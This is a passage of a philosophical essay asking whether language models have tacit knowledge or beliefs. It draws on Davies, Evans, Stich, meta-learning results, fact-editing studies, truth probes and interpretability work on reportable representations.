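Training can also make a large difference when the architecture stays the same. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that recurrent networks could learn thousands of commands such as "walk twice" and still fail to combine a newly learned verb with "twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer in a way that rewarded it for combining words.

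The training method *meta-learning for compositionality* uses many short episodes, each with its own small artificial language. In one episode, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean doing something three times. In the next, both words might mean something else. The network receives example instructions with their outputs, plus a new instruction to carry out. The weights have to contain a way of working out meanings from the examples and combining them, because a fixed list of word meanings would be useless when the meanings keep changing.

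Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a task of this kind, with nonsense words that stood for coloured circles and for operations on them. People produced exactly the right output 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The scores are close partly because the network was trained on typical human mistakes as well as right answers. In three separate tests with commands like "walk twice", the network made errors on at most 0.22% of new combinations. The same kind of transformer without this training made at least seven times as many errors.

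The network still failed on new kinds of sentence structure and when the right output was longer than any it had practised. Woydt, Willig and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that such systems succeed, if at all, only under a narrow definition of the task. The training also practises the skill that the test measures, so the network is weaker evidence that the ability would arise from ordinary training on text. This is no reason to deny that the network has acquired the skill, since people also practise combining words for years.

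The experiment addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge more directly than it addresses Davies's question, because it measures which abilities the network has rather than what causes its outputs. To look for a common cause, we could copy the state for "fep" from an episode where it means "three times" into one where it means "twice". If one mechanism applies the word's meaning, every instruction containing "fep" should then produce three repetitions, whichever colour is repeated.

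## If the constraints are met, is the result knowledge?

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. A state that meets Davies's constraints need not be a belief, or justified, or even true. Budding acknowledges that the word "knowledge" is controversial here, but keeps it to be consistent with Davies and the AI literature. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge implies any stronger kind of knowledge. Chomsky had faced the same complaint about knowledge of grammar, and offered "cognize" as a substitute for "know" to avoid arguing about the word.

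### How tacit knowledge differs from belief

Evans defended tacit knowledge but denied that it was belief. He compared a rat that has learned to avoid a harmful food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only keeps it away from the food, while the person's belief might also lead her to warn a friend or poison an enemy, depending on what else she believes and wants. A speaker's tacit knowledge that "a" refers to John is more like the rat's state, because it only helps her speak and understand her language.

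Stich made a related point in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), where "subdoxastic" means below the level of belief. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a rule of grammar, and an expert tells her that if English has this rule, Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she believed that English had the rule, she would probably conclude that Chomsky was mistaken. But she doesn't draw that conclusion if she knows the rule only tacitly, because her tacit knowledge of it doesn't combine with her beliefs in reasoning.

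Davies emphasised a third difference, which concerns concepts. Most people who pronounce English plurals correctly have no concept of a voiceless consonant, so they can't believe the linguists' rule, which uses that concept. Philosophers say that the state behind their pronunciation has *nonconceptual content*, meaning that it can represent something even if the speaker lacks the concepts needed to say what. Evans held that concepts must be free to recombine, so someone who can think that John is bald and that Mary is tall must also be able to think that John is tall. A mechanism for plural endings doesn't give a speaker any thoughts about consonants that she could recombine in this way.

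By these tests, the small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 has no beliefs about addition. Its circles serve one task, and it has no other states they could combine with in reasoning. Yet it is the clearest case of a strict common cause in a trained network, so strong evidence of tacit knowledge is not evidence of belief.

### Truth and justification

Davies holds that states of tacit knowledge fall outside the scope of justification. We can ask someone why she believes a food is poisonous, and her reasons may be good or bad. Syst's mechanism for initial "b" can work or fail, but she has no reasons for her rule and isn't careless for lacking them.

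Knowledge requires truth, and this requirement is a bigger problem for facts than for grammar. A speaker's own rules largely determine what her version of the language is, so it is hard for them to be false of it. But suppose an edit gives a model a single mechanism that makes it answer "Rome" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The model then meets Davies's constraints for this rule just as well as it would for the true one. We might say that it tacitly knows a rule for answering such questions, but not that it knows the tower is in Rome. Since Budding's main examples are facts, she has more reason than Davies to distinguish these two claims.

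In *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984), the philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected to the idea of unconscious rules. In their view, a rule is something that people can consult, teach, and cite when they correct a mistake. A speaker can't do any of this with a rule she can't recognise, so it is unclear how she differs from someone who doesn't know it. Davies can agree that Syst doesn't use her rules to justify or correct anything, since he requires only that they describe what causes her responses. He can also explain how Syst differs from List, even though they pronounce the same strings, because damage would affect them differently.

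John Searle argued in 1990 that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. His reason was that mental states represent things under particular aspects. For example, someone can want water without wanting H₂O, and Searle thought the brain's physical workings alone could not account for this difference. He also warned against mistaking a mere mechanism for rule-following. When you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the other way, as if your brain were following a rule for keeping the image steady, but Searle held that the brain has only the mechanism and no such rule.

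Davies replied that a state can be about something in several ways. Searle may be right that beliefs and desires require a link to consciousness, but tacit knowledge involves a less demanding kind of aboutness. This answers the argument about water, but the eye reflex is still a problem. We can describe its inputs as registering head movements and its outputs as compensating eye movements, and one mechanism links them, so it seems to meet Davies's constraints. Anyone who accepts those constraints should probably accept that reflexes can embody tacit knowledge too, which makes the term much less impressive when applied to a language model.

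### How isolated are a model's facts?

Evans's test requires one state to serve different purposes. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" can usually also use the fact to suggest an itinerary, set a story or correct a false claim, so its facts look less isolated than a speaker's grammar. But the model might have a separate mechanism for each purpose, just as a reader might have a separate entry for each string.

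The editing results suggest a mixed answer. Edited facts usually carried over to paraphrases but often not to their consequences. Models handled the consequences much better when the fact was in the prompt. By Stich's test, a fact in the prompt is closer to a belief than one edited into the weights. We can't assume that facts learned in ordinary training are equally isolated, since the edits may be clumsy. Still, models also have trouble chaining two facts they learned in training, which suggests that those facts are somewhat isolated too.

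The test of concepts is also hard to apply. A model can write that the Eiffel Tower is tall, that it is made of iron, or that it is in Rome, so it has something like the freedom to recombine that Evans required. This would be better evidence of a concept if the same state contributed to all these sentences. There is evidence that many relations draw on one enriched vector for a subject, so this may sometimes be the case. Even then, the content of that state may not match the words we use for it.

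### What a model is in a position to say

To find out which of a model's states are available for report, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the vector at one position in a given layer would alter the final vectors at that position and later ones. Averaging the results over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. For any vector h in that layer, the lens then gives every token a score:

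scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm is a rescaling step, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. Because J is an average, a high score for a word indicates that the vector generally disposes the model to produce that word, now or later, even if the model doesn't do so this time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

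Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the combinations of a few such word vectors that can make up part of a model's state. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a passage in Spanish. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French. It gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

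The state behind Claude's reports about the language was therefore not what kept it writing in Spanish. So a model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that it tacitly knows the rule, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of its own addition suggested. This resembles the split in human speakers between what they can say about their language and what produces their sentences.

Yet the reportable states affect reasoning and behaviour too. The "French" in the J-space changed Claude's answer about the currency, so one state affected several kinds of inference, as Evans and Stich would expect of a belief. Suppressing the J-space impaired Claude's more complex reasoning, though Claude could still write fluently. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted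 it, and removing the corresponding representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

The boundary between the two kinds of state can shift. A model normally tracks how many characters a line contains without this information entering the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues report that it does enter when a task calls for it, as can the fact that the next word should be an adjective. A speaker's grammar seems more isolated than this, but what enters the J-space is a fact about the current text, not the rule that makes an adjective the right choice. A speaker can likewise notice that a word is plural without being able to state how she forms plurals.

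The J-space is a useful comparison with human report, but the lens identifies it only approximately and mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to express. Much of the work comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although the collection of commentaries includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind of some findings on an open-weight model. The experiments changed a model's activations while it processed a text but left its weights unchanged, so they don't show whether the knowledge stored in those weights, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, is tacit.

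### Does "tacit" fit the Eiffel Tower?

Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview with Budding, describes tacit knowledge as knowledge we have but find difficult to articulate. In that sense, "tacit" is a poor fit for knowledge of the tower's location, which a chatbot can state when asked. The word fits better in Davies's sense, because a model's answers can have a common cause whether or not the model can state the fact.

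With facts, following the rule almost amounts to stating it. A model that follows the rule that prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location lead to "Paris" will produce the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". By contrast, when Syst follows her rule for initial "b", she makes a b sound but doesn't say anything about letters. A model's statement of a fact may therefore come directly from the mechanism in question, whereas its statement of a grammatical rule may come from what it learned from grammar books.

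Budding also suggests two ways of separating tacit from explicit knowledge that don't depend on what the system can say. On the epistemic version, a rule is tacit if an observer has to do a lot of interpretive work to find it. This seems unsatisfactory because better instruments could make a model's knowledge explicit without changing the model. On the metaphysical version, a rule is tacit only if nobody could describe its internal cause in terms of meaning, even in principle. This seems unsatisfactory too, because a mechanism that we had correctly identified as storing the tower's location would no longer count as tacit, even though Budding hopes for just this kind of discovery. It is simpler to reserve "explicit" for rules that the system has to look up, and to say that a fact can be stored tacitly even if the model can state it.

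### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when we should credit a model with belief instead. They reject the argument that a model can't track truth because its training rewards only the prediction of text. Natural selection rewards reproduction, they point out, yet people track the truth about many things. A model might do so too, because it helps with prediction. They look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and they propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

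- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- *Uniformity*: we can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- *Use*: the model draws on it in deciding what to output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a criterion. One earlier study trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones, but its data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a state could be perfectly consistent while tracking what most Westerners believe rather than what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, but add that better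 methods might still reveal a more uniform representation. Another study found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

To test for use, we could push a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that state. This resembles Davies's test by revision, but the two accounts require different things. Syst's mechanisms fail the standard of coherence because they can't mark a statement as true or combine "initial 'b' has a b sound" with another statement. Similarly, a model could have one mechanism that completes every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location without using any state that marks sentences as true. To check whether the mechanism is connected to such a state, we could edit the fact in the model and see whether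 a well-tested truth probe's output changes for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

A state that met all four standards might still not be knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success. They therefore leave justification aside, much as Davies does.

### Abilities, agents and explanations

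In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Defining knowledge by abilities makes it easier to attribute, but it doesn't distinguish Syst from List, since both can read all 125 strings. Someone who wants to know how a model does a task still needs evidence about what causes its behavior.

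Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents when they are only models. One might similarly say that a weather model predicts rain without knowing that it will rain. If this objection is right, a language model has no projects of its own for its states to serve, so Evans's test for belief can't be applied. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense survives the objection because he requires only a system with meaningful inputs and outputs, not an agent, which also shows how weak his requirement is.

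Nardi Lam took up the idea before Budding, in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022). According to Budding, Lam argues that research on explaining AI systems should aim to identify and describe tacit knowledge, but doesn't show that networks can have any. Lam's proposal helps make clear what an explanation has to establish. Suppose someone says a loan program refuses applicants because they have low incomes. If this only summarises the refusals, the program may conform to the rule for some other reason, such as a separate response to each postcode. If it is a claim of tacit knowledge, the program must have a mechanism that responds to low income, and changing that mechanism should change the decisions accordingly.

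### What the label adds

A shared internal cause of a network's answers means little by itself, since the whole network is such a cause. Calling the cause "tacit knowledge" also implies that the answers form a pattern in terms of meaning, that the cause is specific to this pattern, and that revising the cause would revise the answers to match. The label therefore lets us predict how the network would respond to untested wordings and untested damage. We could make the same predictions by saying that the network is causally systematic relative to the pattern. That phrase is clumsier, but it is less likely to suggest that the network believes something or has grounds for it.

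The label doesn't imply understanding either. Someone who understands that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can work out that a visitor to Berlin won't see it there, whereas a mechanism that only completes sentences about the tower's location could meet the constraints without supporting any such inference. According to Budding's dissertation, the opacity of language models makes it difficult to assess whether we should credit them with understanding. But opacity can't be the only difficulty. We can inspect every connection in the small reading network with 15 connections, and it tacitly knows all 15 letter-sound rules, yet we would hardly say it understands what a letter is.
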